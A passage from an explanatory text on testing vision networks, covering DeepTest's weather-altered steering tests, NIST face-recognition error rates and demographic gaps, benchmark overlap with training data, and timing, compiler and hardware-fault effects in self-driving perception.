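Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, an early tool for such tests. They tried it on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that had come second, third and sixth in a public contest run by the online school Udacity. Each network computed a steering angle from camera images and did not control braking or acceleration. DeepTest changed the brightness or contrast of the images, shifted, stretched, sheared, rotated or blurred them, and added fog and rain with Photoshop filters.

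Nobody had recorded the right steering angle for the altered images. Tian and colleagues reasoned that fog does not change where the road goes, so the human driver's angle for the original image should still be roughly right. Software testers call such an expected link between two runs a metamorphic relation. Several angles can be safe on the same stretch of road, so DeepTest accepted an answer if

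(human angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ sets the tolerance. Angles run from −1 to 1. With an MSE of 0.06 and λ at 5, the network has to be wrong by about 0.55 on that scale before DeepTest reports an error. Large rotations and shifts really do change the right angle, so for these simple changes the researchers also left out any setting that noticeably raised the network's average error.

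At λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors across the three networks. The count depends heavily on the tolerance:

| Tolerance λ | Simple changes | Rain | Fog | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

Most of the rain errors disappear at the loosest setting, but nearly a third of the fog errors remain, so fog caused much larger mistakes. Rambo produced 4,112 of the 4,448 fog errors at λ = 5. Chauffeur made far fewer errors in fog but 650 in rain, against 27 for Rambo. On the original images the two networks had almost the same error, 0.05 for Rambo and 0.06 for Chauffeur. This is an example of the underspecification problem, because nobody could have predicted from the contest scores which network would do worse in fog.

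The researchers checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be safe steering, though they describe this check as subjective. A more serious limitation is that DeepTest scored recorded images and no car followed the steering angles, so a bad angle in one frame had no effect on the next. The claim that many of the errors could lead to fatal crashes is therefore a guess. The counts also cannot be converted to error rates without the number of altered images each is based on.

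A smaller experiment with Epoch does compare clean and degraded images. The network's mean squared error was 0.10 on the originals, 0.13 with added rain and 0.18 with added fog. Tian and colleagues then retrained it on two thirds of the altered images and tested it on the rest. The error fell to 0.07 in rain and 0.10 in fog, and to 0.09 on the originals. Developers can therefore repair a weakness once a test has exposed it. However, the same filters produced the fog for training and testing, so the experiment does not establish that the network would improve in real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones.

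### Neuron coverage

DeepTest needed some way to choose among endless combinations of changes. Programmers who test ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run, since a line that never ran could contain an undiscovered bug. DeepTest used a similar measure for networks:

neuron coverage = units activated by at least one test image ÷ all units

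A unit counted as activated if its scaled output was above 0.2. The program applied two random changes to an image, kept the result if it activated units that no earlier image had, and then tried the successful changes again. For Chauffeur's image network, 100 ordinary images activated 46% of the units. A guided search that produced 254 altered images raised this to 88%.

The researchers' own results show an obvious weakness in coverage as a measure. In the largest of Rambo's three subnetworks, 100 unaltered images activated 97% of the units. A tester relying on coverage would have had almost nothing left to look for there, yet Rambo failed thousands of times in fog. Tian and colleagues supported the measure by showing that it varied with the steering angle, but the correlation was strong only for Epoch, at 0.78. For Chauffeur and Rambo, it was statistically significant but very weak, at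 −0.10 and −0.11.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, describe later studies that were even less favourable to neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that it had no strong or positive correlation with the number of defects a test set reveals. Li and colleagues compared test sets of equal size with different shares of misclassified images, and the coverage measures did not distinguish between them. Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation with robustness. The analogy with code fails because a unit in a network, unlike a line of code written for a particular job, contributes a little to many decisions, so activating it once tests very few of them.

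Xie and colleagues proposed a replacement that follows paths through the network. The method works backwards from the network's answer to calculate how much each unit contributed, and the units that contributed most in each layer form the path. A test image adds to the coverage if its path differs from those of the training images. Switching off the units on these paths changed the network's answer in 98.9% of cases on average, so the paths do matter to the decision. The new measures also distinguished test sets with more natural errors from those with fewer. The experiments used image classifiers on four standard datasets and did not test driving networks in conditions such as rain.

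### From one camera to a full set of sensors

DeepTest altered only camera images. A robotaxi with cameras, lidar and radar can fail in more ways but also has more ways to recover. Fog scatters laser light, so a realistic lidar test has to remove distant points and add false ones near the car. Dirt on a lens may block one camera's view without affecting the others. If a tester adds fog to the images but not to the lidar recording, a detector that combines both will probably perform better than it would in real fog, which degrades both sensors.

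The percentage drop in a score can mislead if it is reported alone. Suppose one detector falls from a score of 80 to 60 in fog, and another from 50 to 45. The first loses 25% of its score and the second only 10%, but the first is still the better detector in fog. A buyer therefore needs the scores before and after each change in conditions, including when a tester switches off a sensor. A large network can do surprisingly badly in that test. If every training example had all cameras working, a black image from one of them is an out-of-distribution input, and the network may do worse with it than a network built without that camera.

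Tests of physical adversarial objects, such as printed patches, have to include movement. The pattern changes in size and angle as the car approaches, so one that fools the detector in a single photograph may have no effect on how the car drives. If the car's tracker works like CenterPoint's, an attack would have to hide an object in at least four frames in a row. A useful test would therefore measure the distance at which the car first tracks the object steadily, with and without the pattern, and compare it with the car's stopping distance. The test also needs an ordinary poster of the same size as a control, because any large printed sheet might confuse the detector.

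An end-to-end network may not output a list of objects that testers can score. Testers can instead compare its planned path with a human driver's, as DeepTest did with steering angles, but letting the car follow the path in a simulator gives better evidence because it shows whether small errors build up.

### Face recognition by type of photograph

NIST runs a continuing test of 1:1 face matching on photographs that it does not release. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* gives the results as they stood on 19 October 2026, when NIST's summary table listed 451 algorithms, one for each developer. Neurotechnology sells one of them. The table shows the false non-match rate (FNMR) at a fixed false match rate (FMR):

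| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Neurotechnology | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.23% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 0.96% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 0.35% | 4.70% |
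| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 3.78% | 13.17% |

The third and fourth rows come closest to a controlled experiment, because the two image collections stay the same and the testers keep only pairs in which the head has turned sideways by at least 45 degrees. The turn raised the false rejection rate of Neurotechnology's algorithm fivefold, from 0.19% to 0.96%. The lowest rate in each row rose much less, from 0.14% to 0.24%. Twelve years of ageing made almost no difference to the leading algorithms, although it raised the median rate by more than a third.

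Kiosk photographs remain difficult for all the algorithms. Even at a threshold that allows ten times as many false matches as in the border test, the best algorithm rejected one genuine pair in 30. The kiosk takes pictures without an operator, and Neurotechnology notes that many faces look downwards, some are partly cut off, and some pictures include other people. The table does not show how much each of these problems contributes, because the collections also differ in other ways. The results still suggest that an airport might gain more from a better camera position than from a better algorithm.

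The gaps between products are also large. On pairs of border photographs, the median developer's false rejection rate was 17 times the best developer's. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* put the newcomer Iris ID 112th in this category, with a false rejection rate of 1.08%. A general claim about face recognition is therefore a poor guide to the product at a particular gate, especially an old product. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the scientist who presents NIST's face tests, illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2014 gave them a similarity score that 48% of pairs of different people would reach. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million such pairs would reach.

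### Searches among millions of faces

For some years, the best algorithms have been very accurate in searches with good photographs. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in 2023 that an Idemia algorithm had a 99.88% success rate in the test with 12 million mugshots. In Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, on the same older series of tests, the best competitor missed 0.12% of enrolled people at a threshold where 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery returned somebody. If comparisons were independent, a 0.3% false positive rate for searches among 12 million faces would require a false match rate of about one in 4 billion per comparison.

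Much of the difficulty comes from this strict threshold. Neurotechnology's own algorithm missed 0.65% of people at that setting, but it failed to rank the right person first in only 0.13% of searches. In at least 0.52% of searches, the right person ranked first but scored below the threshold. An automatic gate would have turned these people away, although a detective who looked at the top candidate would have found them.

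Grother tried a less formal test on himself. He added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten current algorithms. They could rank him first from a photograph in full profile and from another with his head tilted by 55 degrees. With at least one picture, he was still not among the first 50 candidates. A test of one face can't give an error rate, but the results agree with his list of what still causes errors in NIST's tests: very poor images, many years of ageing, children and injuries.

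### When poor images match strangers

Grother shows that a poor photograph of a face can match the wrong person rather than nobody. In one of his examples, a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels received a high similarity score against a picture of a different person. In another test, both error rates rose as the head turned further from the camera. If an operator sets a threshold for one false match in a million on good frontal photographs, the false match rate on turned or tiny faces can be much higher.

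This matters because the operator would have no reason to suspect it. False rejections cause queues and complaints, while a false match at a gate usually passes unnoticed. Grother advises keeping anomalous images away from the network altogether. He calls the range of conditions in which recognition should work the "capture envelope". For a portrait, his limits are 8 degrees for tilting the head towards a shoulder and 5 degrees for turning or nodding. Software can check such limits before any comparison, so a runtime check has a clear purpose here and needs no new theory.

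Some people are hard to tell apart even in good photographs. In a test with 12 million mugshots, Grother attributes the highest similarity scores between supposed strangers to twins, siblings and people enrolled twice under different names. About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins. Apple states a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID when the other person is a random stranger, but warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

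### False rejections and false matches in different groups

Poorly taken photographs often cause false rejections. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of dark skin in poor light, fair skin in an overexposed picture, and very tall or very short people whose faces are photographed at an angle because nobody adjusts the camera. It measures false rejections by comparing airport photographs with high-quality portraits, with the threshold set for an overall false match rate of one in 100,000. Better lighting and an adjustable camera can reduce the gap in false rejections between groups without changing the network.

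False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. An algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, for instance because its training data included few people from that group. NIST measures this by comparing photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using a threshold that gives three false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall.

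Grother shows the result for one algorithm, by the company Innovatrics, on men aged 20 to 35. The intended false match rate is about one in 33,000. Two men born in Poland matched falsely in about one comparison in 24,000, two men born in Vietnam in one in 1,600, and two men born in Ghana in one in 1,550. A man born in Poland and a man born in Ghana matched in about one in a million comparisons or fewer. If a tester pairs people at random, many pairs are as easy to tell apart as these last two men, so the average can look excellent even though two Ghanaian men are much more likely to be confused. The harder pairs matter because an impostor would sensibly borrow a passport from someone who looks like him.

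The gaps can be larger in searches. NIST built a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions and searched it with 858,098 visa-style photographs, including some of people who were not in the gallery. For one algorithm, it highlights a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. It also highlights a ratio of 19 for West African women, and a case in which no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. The last case shows that large differences are avoidable, at least on this gallery.

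These ratios partly reflect the makeup of the gallery, which had 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches come mostly from a person's own group, East Asian women had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as East European women, so their ratio of 200 would fall to about 60 per comparison. West African women had fewer chances, so their ratio would rise from 19 to about 50. The correction is rough because some people had several photographs in the gallery, but it shows why an operator cannot apply NIST's ratios to a gallery with a different mix.

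The same threshold applies to everybody, because the system usually cannot adjust it to the person in the picture. Raising it to reduce false matches in the worst-affected group increases false rejections in every group. Which error matters more depends on the use. Someone falsely rejected at a staff entrance has to try again, while a false match in a police search can contribute to the arrest of an innocent person.

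### When test faces appear in the training data

Public benchmarks can also include people who appear in a network's training data, a problem that NIST's unreleased photographs largely avoid. In a preprint, Dai and colleagues removed these people from the test while keeping the network fixed. The network had been trained on WebFace42M, which contains 42 million images of about 2 million people. WebFace42M's creators had published a procedure for removing people who also appear in any of several benchmarks, including IJB-C, a widely used test of 3,531 subjects.

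To find any remaining overlap, the researchers compared one image of each person in WebFace42M with the test faces, using a separate network trained on another collection. They recorded the highest similarity score for each test person. The highest of 2 million scores will be fairly large even if the person isn't there, so they needed to estimate the best score for an absent person. They took 4,000 people from the training collection, hid each one's own entry and searched for the best match among the others. Half of these best scores were below 0.396, and 99.9% were below 0.521. The audit therefore flagged a test person as present if their score was above 0.521, whereas the WebFace42M team had simply chosen a threshold of 0.7.

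The audit flagged 510 people in IJB-C, or 14.3%, and 148 of them scored above the old threshold of 0.7. It also flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3, an older training collection that the researchers used as a test set. One annotator then checked 100 of the IJB-C flags. In 42 cases, the training picture was blank or too poor to judge. In 40 of the other 58, the pictures showed the same person, or 69.2% when the cases are weighted by how common each range of scores was. The estimated real overlap in IJB-C is therefore roughly 9.9%.

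The review shows that the calibration was less exact than it seems. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% should produce about four wrong flags among the people in IJB-C, but the review implies about 157. The calibration used faces from the training collection, and the test photographs evidently behave differently, partly because blank or damaged training pictures produce false matches. If all the cases that could not be judged were wrong, the confirmed share would be 51%. Even then, the overlap would be far larger than the published cleaning procedure should have left.

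### How overlap lowers the threshold

The main experiment used MS1MV3 because most of its people appear in WebFace42M and about 10,000 do not. Dai and colleagues tested a network trained on WebFace42M, first on everyone in MS1MV3 and then only on those the audit had not flagged, after merging the entries of people who appeared under two names. They set the threshold separately for each test to give the same false match rate.

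| False match rate | FNMR, all people | FNMR, overlap removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The network had learned to separate the people in its training data, so even the most similar strangers among them received fairly low scores. This made no difference for nearly all pairs, and the 99.9th percentile of stranger scores was about 0.15 whether or not the network had seen the people in training. But the score that only one pair of strangers in a million exceeded was 0.31 for people it had seen and 0.53 for people it had not. A strict threshold depends entirely on these few highest scores. It was 0.34 with everybody in the test, but had to rise to 0.53 once the people who were also in the training data were removed, and many more genuine pairs then fell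 below it.

Genuine pairs of unfamiliar people also score lower. At the old threshold of 0.34, the network rejected 4.72% of them, compared with 1.38% when everybody was included. Unfamiliar faces therefore multiplied the rejection rate by 3.4, and the higher threshold multiplied it by another 4.1, to 19.14%. The effect of unfamiliar faces is similar at all three false match rates, while the effect of the higher threshold grows from almost nothing at one in 10,000.

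An operator who adopted the old threshold of 0.34 would also weaken security, because the gate would accept more strangers than its specification allows. On unfamiliar people, that threshold gives a false match rate between one in a million and one in 10,000.

The researchers ruled out the smaller size of the second test as the cause by drawing 20 random groups of the same size from the full set. The rejection rate stayed between 1.24% and 1.87% at one in a million. But each random group consists mostly of people in the training data, so this control cannot show whether the remaining 10,000 people were harder to recognise in the first place, perhaps because they are less famous and have worse or wrongly labelled pictures. The merging step may also have missed people listed under two names, which could explain some of the highest "stranger" scores. Testing both groups with a network trained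 on neither collection would help to settle this.

Some evidence suggests that training is a cause. For a public network trained on a smaller part of the same collection, the rate of rejecting genuine pairs rose only 6.6 times after the cleaning, as expected if its training data included fewer of the people in the test. This network rejected 3.2 times as many genuine pairs as the larger network on the full test, but only 1.5 times as many after the cleaning. The ranking of the networks did not change, but much of the top network's lead came from faces in its training data. The direction of the effect is convincing, but the factor of 13.9 is less certain. Its 95% interval of 11.5 to 17.2 covers chance variation but not these other explanations. The audit is also hard to repeat because WebFace42M is no longer available from its official site.

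Overlap also affects tests made for a changed condition, such as people wearing medical masks. The same audit flagged 60% and 49% of the people in two popular masked-face benchmarks, both assembled from lists of Chinese celebrities. It flagged 0.3% or fewer in three others, whose makers took their own photographs. Benchmarks with original photographs are therefore better for measuring how masks affect the recognition of unfamiliar travellers.

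### Why 3,531 people are too few

Published results often give IJB-C scores at a false match rate of one in a million. The benchmark specifies 15.6 million comparisons between different people, which should produce about 16 false matches at that rate. That is too few for the rule of 30 but enough for a looser rule of ten that is common in computer vision. Many of these comparisons, however, repeat the same two people in different photographs. The benchmark's 3,531 people form only 6.2 million different pairs, so counting each pair once gives about six expected false matches. Meeting the rule of ten on this count would require 4,473 people.

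Even these pairs are not independent. Dai and colleagues measured the effect by drawing 1,000 random samples of people from the benchmark and recording how much the false match rate varied. They then calculated how many independent comparisons would give the same variation:

effective number = p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the measured rate

where p is the false match rate. At one in a million the answer was 2.7 million, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.9 million. That supports fewer than three independent false matches. At one in 100,000 the benchmark supports about 15 false matches, and at one in 10,000 about 121, so only the last satisfies the rule of 30.

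To get enough people, the researchers reversed the approach. They chose a public network trained on MS1MV3, removed everyone flagged as belonging to MS1MV3 from WebFace42M, and sampled 150,000 of the remaining people. At a false match rate of one in a million, the network rejected 18.5% of genuine pairs when they used four random pictures of each person, and 0.85% when they used the first four. The first pictures that a web search returns tend to look alike, and the choice of pictures changed the error rate by a factor of about 22, more than the overlap did in the main experiment. A low error rate on a public benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who is in the pictures and how they were chosen.

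### Masks, replays and injected video

These false match rates all concern strangers who are not trying to deceive the system. In a presentation attack, somebody shows the camera a printed photograph, a screen playing a video or a mask. According to Grother, the attacker may want to be accepted as another person or to avoid matching their own earlier record, for example after a refused visa. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or synthetic video directly into the software. Faces are especially exposed because photographs of them are easy to find online, whereas usable fingerprints and iris images are much harder to obtain.

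A better recognition network does not solve this, because the network is trained to give a high similarity score whenever the video shows the right person's face. Systems therefore add a separate attack detector, and testers report two error rates for it: the share of attacks it accepts and the share of genuine users it rejects as attackers. They need to report the first rate separately for each type of attack. If a detector stops all of 100 independent attempts with paper masks, its failure rate on such masks is probably below 3% by the rule of three, but the test does not measure its failure rate on silicone masks or injected video. Injected video has no physical mask edge or screen reflection to detect, so the software has to establish whether the picture came from a trusted camera.

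Results on one type of attack can transfer badly to another, as with morphing. A morph is a single image made from two faces that resembles both, so two people might be able to use the same passport. According to Grother, software that examines only the suspect image can work well on morphs from a program represented in its training data, but does not generalise to other morphing methods. At a border, the software can also compare the passport image with a live photograph, which works more generally because it relies on the person's identity instead of traces left by one program. The passport office lacks this second image, so a laboratory score obtained with a live photograph does not apply there.

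### From a laboratory result to a rate in use

Laboratory tests are good at identifying causes. For example, Epoch's steering error rose from 0.10 to 0.18 when fog was the only change. To predict how many errors a system will make, its operator also has to know how often each condition occurs. In Neurotechnology's results, sideways-turned heads raised false rejections by 0.77 percentage points. That would mean about 8 extra rejections per 100,000 travellers if one in 100 turned that far from the camera, and about 150 if one in five did. Laboratory tests cannot measure that proportion, because it depends on where the airport puts the camera and how hurried the passengers are. The frequency of attacks is even harder to predict, because people who find an attack that works will use it more often.

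## Measuring the computation as it runs: delays, hardware faults and performance counters

Most laboratory tests score a network's answers without considering how long they took to compute. A self-driving car needs answers quickly, and its processor can malfunction. Engineers can study both problems by timing each step of the computation, deliberately corrupting values and reading the counters built into the chip. Timings and counter readings don't have to be compared with a correct answer, so a car could collect them while driving.

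### Why a late detection is a wrong one

A detection describes the road at the moment the camera took the picture. A person half a metre wide who walks at 1.4 metres a second moves by their own width in 0.36 seconds. If the network takes that long to output a box, the person may have already walked out of the area it marks.

The car moves too. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, cite a requirement that a car in town at 40 kilometres an hour should update its picture of the road every metre, which leaves less than 100 milliseconds for each update. At that speed the car covers 11.1 metres a second, so

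distance before the result arrives = 11.1 m/s × 0.1 s = 1.1 m

braking distance at 7 m/s² = 11.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 8.8 m

The car stops after about 10 metres, not counting the time needed for planning and for the brakes to act. If the result takes two seconds instead, the car covers 22 metres before it starts to brake. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the car stops in time in the first case but hits the child without slowing down in the second.

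Ordinary benchmarks don't account for the time a detector takes to process a frame. With their CPT testbed, Liu and colleagues scored more than 400 object detectors both against the frame each had processed and against the newest frame at the time it finished. Slower detectors tended to do better against the frame they had processed, but accuracy against the newest frame fell as inference time rose. The researchers emulated the delay by applying an average rate of change, taken from driving video, for every 33 milliseconds, so the method itself produces some of the decline. Still, a developer who picks a detector by its benchmark score alone may get one that does worse on the road.

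### Where the variation comes from

A safety argument needs more than an average processing time, because the car needs results on every frame. In 2022 Liu and colleagues timed seven networks used for driving tasks. They used one program to time individual functions, another to record activity on the graphics processor, and Linux perf to read the main processor's event counters.

| Network | Task | Mean time | Slowest minus fastest |
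|---|---|---|---|
| LaneNet | Lanes | 82 ms | 282 ms |
| PINet | Lanes | 127 ms | 263 ms |
| Faster R-CNN | Objects | 413 ms | 128 ms |
| Mask R-CNN | Objects | 266 ms | 104 ms |
| SSD | Objects | 144 ms | 70 ms |
| YOLOv3 | Objects | 173 ms | 57 ms |
| Deeplabv3 | Labelling every pixel | 149 ms | 19 ms |

LaneNet finished within 160 milliseconds more than 95% of the time, but its slowest run took 340. The car's scheduler could reserve 340 milliseconds for every run, which would usually waste more than half of that time, or reserve 160 and have up to one run in 20 finish late. The true worst case could be longer than 340 milliseconds, since the slowest time observed tends to increase as testers add runs.

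Alcon, Brando and colleagues point out in *Main Sources of Variability and Non-Determinism in AD Software* that a network with fixed weights consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which involve the same number of steps for any image of a given size. Some chips save time by skipping multiplications by zero, but the researchers expect this to matter little in current systems. They look for the causes of variable running times in steps whose work depends on the scene, in programs that compete for the same memory and processor, and in the software that passes messages between modules.

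The 2022 measurements largely support them. Faster R-CNN first proposes places where an object might be and then examines each one, so it has more to process on a busy street. The number of objects it detected had a correlation of 0.98 with the time spent on the final processing step. For YOLOv3, which checks a fixed set of positions, the correlation was only 0.43. YOLOv3's time varied little, and most of that variation came from the network itself. The standard deviation of its total time was 2% of the mean when it ran alone under the default scheduler, but 15% when a second network ran on the same board. The argument from matrix multiplication therefore works for a network of this kind when it has a computer to itself, which is rare in a car.

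A network can run faster when it is missing lanes and objects. When Liu and colleagues added artificial rain to the images, both networks they tried ran faster in the heaviest rain, and PINet's mean time fell from 229 to 190 milliseconds. The networks proposed and detected fewer lanes and objects, although the same ones were still in the scene. An alarm that reacts only to slow results would not catch these missed detections.

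Alcon and colleagues also replayed one 35-second recording 1,000 times through Apollo, a complete open-source driving system led by Baidu, from the same starting state each time. The module that detects obstacles in lidar data processed between 512 and 535 messages per replay, and its average time per message ranged from 23 to 30 milliseconds. In one replay it was slow on two messages in a row. Its buffer could hold only one message, so newer data overwrote the next two before the module read them. It then processed every later message, but with a lag. Neither the lost messages nor the lag can be seen from an average processing time.

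This complicates crash investigations. Running a fixed network on a stored image will normally reproduce its answer, but a replay of the whole recording may process different frames and lead to a different decision. Investigators therefore also need a log of which messages each module used and how old they were. The same data would also support a simple runtime monitor, because software can check the age of a frame without any information about the network.

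The networks available in CPT for three perception tasks can be combined in more than 19 million ways, too many to time in advance. Running times can vary widely even on powerful hardware. Liu and colleagues timed 464 detectors on a workstation with four graphics cards, and for many of them the range of running times was more than half the mean. A manufacturer therefore has to time the combination it intends to ship, on the computer that will run it.

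### PP-DNN: processing fewer frames

A car has to combine the results of several networks, and the longest delays occur at this step. In a 2022 prototype, a localisation program and two networks shared a camera stream. Combined results came 773 milliseconds apart on average, and the longest gap was more than 10 seconds.

Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, traced such delays to a queue of old frames. Their camera stream supplied a frame every 33 milliseconds, but the three networks sharing one graphics card took 257, 311 and 366 milliseconds to process one. The networks often worked on outdated frames, and the fusion step had to wait until all three had processed nearly the same frame. The combined result took almost two seconds, more than twice the sum of the three inference times.

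The PP-DNN system sends fewer frames to the large networks. It shrinks each frame to 25 by 25 grey pixels and compares it with the previous one. A frame counts as critical if the image has changed enough, if a small tracking program has lost objects, if the traffic situation requires it, or if too much time has passed since the last critical frame. PP-DNN can also crop the frame to the areas that contain objects. A dispatcher drops frames for any network that has fallen too far behind, and a predictor fills the gaps, mostly by moving earlier detections along at their last estimated speed.

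The researchers tested several versions on recorded driving video. The last column gives the share of objects that the live system reported in roughly the right place, out of all those the same detector found when it had time to process every frame.

| Version | Mean delay | Slowest minus fastest | Frames with a combined result | Objects found live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process everything | 1,989 ms | 1,640 ms | 8.6% | 15% |
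| Dispatcher only | 434 ms | 434 ms | 8.1% | 56% |
| Dispatcher and predictor | 276 ms | 484 ms | 73.2% | 48% |
| Full PP-DNN | 349 ms | 607 ms | 62.5% | 42% |

At 40 kilometres an hour, the full system cut the distance the car travels before a combined result is ready from 22 metres to 3.9. On a second dataset with 12 frames a second, the mean delay fell from 1,628 to 632 milliseconds. Most of the improvement came from discarding old frames. Two of the three networks ran at almost the same speed as before. On the first dataset, the version without cropping beat the full system on every measure in the table, though the full system was slightly better at finding lanes and labelling pixels.

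PP-DNN is a large improvement on a poor baseline, but it does not meet the target of 100 milliseconds, and its slowest result took 666 milliseconds. The pixel-labelling network processed only 322 frames while the system produced 1,642 combined results, so at least 80% of those results relied partly on predicted labels. The last column does not measure real accuracy, because a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame has no effect on it. The tests replayed recordings and did not use the results to steer a car.

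### The same network, built twice

Before a trained network can run efficiently in a car, a compiler has to turn it into a program for the car's chip. The compiler merges layers, may store numbers with fewer bits, and picks a small routine, called a kernel, for each operation. In *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, Shafi, Pandit and colleagues compiled each trained network three times and compared the results.

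Builds of the same network made with Nvidia's compiler, TensorRT, did not always agree. Pairs of builds of the image classifier Inception v3 disagreed on 296 to 497 test images. Across the networks tested, 0.1–0.8% of answers differed. Compiling changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an accuracy benchmark would not have revealed the disagreements. Where two builds of another classifier disagreed, their probabilities differed by only 0.001 to 0.007, which was enough to change which of two almost equally probable classes ranked first.

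The speeds differed much more. One build of the object detector RetinaNet took 9.1 milliseconds per image and another took 14.7. While building the program, TensorRT times several kernels for each operation and keeps the fastest. When two are almost equally fast, small timing fluctuations determine which one it keeps.

Shafi and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to save the list of chosen kernels and reuse it for later builds. The answers then matched on every image, and the times agreed to within 0.02 milliseconds. Two open-source compilers gave consistent answers without this because they compare each optimised step with the original, but accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points in most cases and their builds still varied in speed. Engineers can therefore solve this problem before the car leaves the factory, without a runtime monitor, but they have to test the exact build they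 ship and time it again whenever they recompile.

### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

A high-energy particle that strikes a chip can flip a bit in an intermediate result. Often this has no visible effect, but sometimes the program returns a wrong answer without an error message, a failure that engineers call silent data corruption. The fault is transient, so the next run is normal.

In the four-unit network from Gopinath and colleagues, whether a bit flip changes the answer depends on which unit it hits. For the input (1, −1), c is 1 while b and d are 0, so the network outputs class 1. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a zero turns it into 2. If b becomes 2, c falls to 0.6 and d stays at 0, so the network still outputs class 1. If d becomes 2, it exceeds c, which is still 1, and the network outputs the other class.

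To find out how often a fault matters, researchers cause faults on purpose. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, wrote a tool that runs a network up to a chosen layer, corrupts the layer's output, computes the remaining layers and records the answer. Repeating this many times gives one of the two factors in

rate of silent wrong answers = rate of faults × share of faults that change the answer

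The rate of faults has to come from elsewhere, such as radiation tests or records of chips in use.

Laskar and colleagues tested 30 image classifiers and asked which mistakes would be dangerous in a car. Mistaking a bus for a cab is harmless because the car brakes anyway, but the car may not brake if the classifier labels the bus an albatross. About 5% of the networks' ordinary mistakes were dangerous, compared with as much as 40% of their mistakes when faults were injected. Ordinary mistakes usually confuse things that look alike, whereas a flipped bit can drastically change a number in the computation regardless of what the picture shows. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the abstract reports up to four times, while a rise from 5% to 40% is eightfold.

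Ordinary classification mistakes are far more common than errors caused by hardware faults. Laskar and colleagues cite popular classifiers that get at least 14% of test photographs wrong. If 5% of these errors are dangerous, the classifiers make about 7 dangerous errors per 1,000 images. Even if every hardware fault changed the answer and 40% of the changes were dangerous, faults would have to occur in one run in 56 to cause as many dangerous errors, and real faults are much rarer than that.

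A car can also tolerate a transient fault more easily than a recognition error, because the fault spoils one frame and a tracker like CenterPoint's can bridge three. Unlike a recognition error, the fault would almost certainly disappear if the network ran again on the same frame, so a mismatch between the two runs would expose it. But a second run doubles the work for a computer that may already be running late. Published protection methods add less work, but Laskar and colleagues report that some slow a network by up to 48% even when no fault occurs.

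At a face check, one corrupted comparison can decide the outcome, but it will probably reject the traveller. If a fault makes one of the 512 numbers in an embedding enormous, scaling the embedding to length 1 shrinks the other 511 almost to zero. The similarity to any other face is then close to plus or minus a single number from that face's embedding, typically about 0.04. That is far below the thresholds of 0.34 to 0.53 in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, so a genuine traveller would have to try again and an impostor would also be rejected.

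### Hardware signals as alarms

Processors have performance counters that record events such as cache misses. A cache is a small, fast memory, and a miss means the processor had to fetch data from somewhere slower. Programmers use these counters to speed up software, but the counts also depend a little on the data, so some researchers have tried using them to detect abnormal inputs.

Different images cause different units in a network to output zero, and some software and chips save work when that happens. An image with more candidate objects also creates more work in later steps. An image altered to pass for a stop sign may activate a combination of units that real stop signs seldom activate, and so cause an unusual number of cache misses. A detector that uses these counts needs a baseline record of them for many ordinary images of each class. It raises an alarm if the counts for a new image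 fall outside the usual range.

Chip makers can add counters that follow an AI accelerator's own operations in more detail. An antenna near the chip can also pick up its electromagnetic emissions. These come from changes in the current the chip draws as its bits switch, and their pattern depends partly on the data. None of these methods needs access to the network's weights or activations, so they would suit an airport that has bought a sealed face-recognition product.

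The weakness follows from Alcon and colleagues' point about matrix multiplication. If the chip performs the same multiplications whatever the picture shows, the counts hardly change, and such a detector loses much of the signal it needs. The same regularity makes the network's timing dependable.

Published results conflict. The papers on AdvHunter, which reads a processor's performance counters, and SAMURAI, which adds counters to an AI chip, report high detection rates for adversarial inputs, but a 2020 study found no robust pattern.

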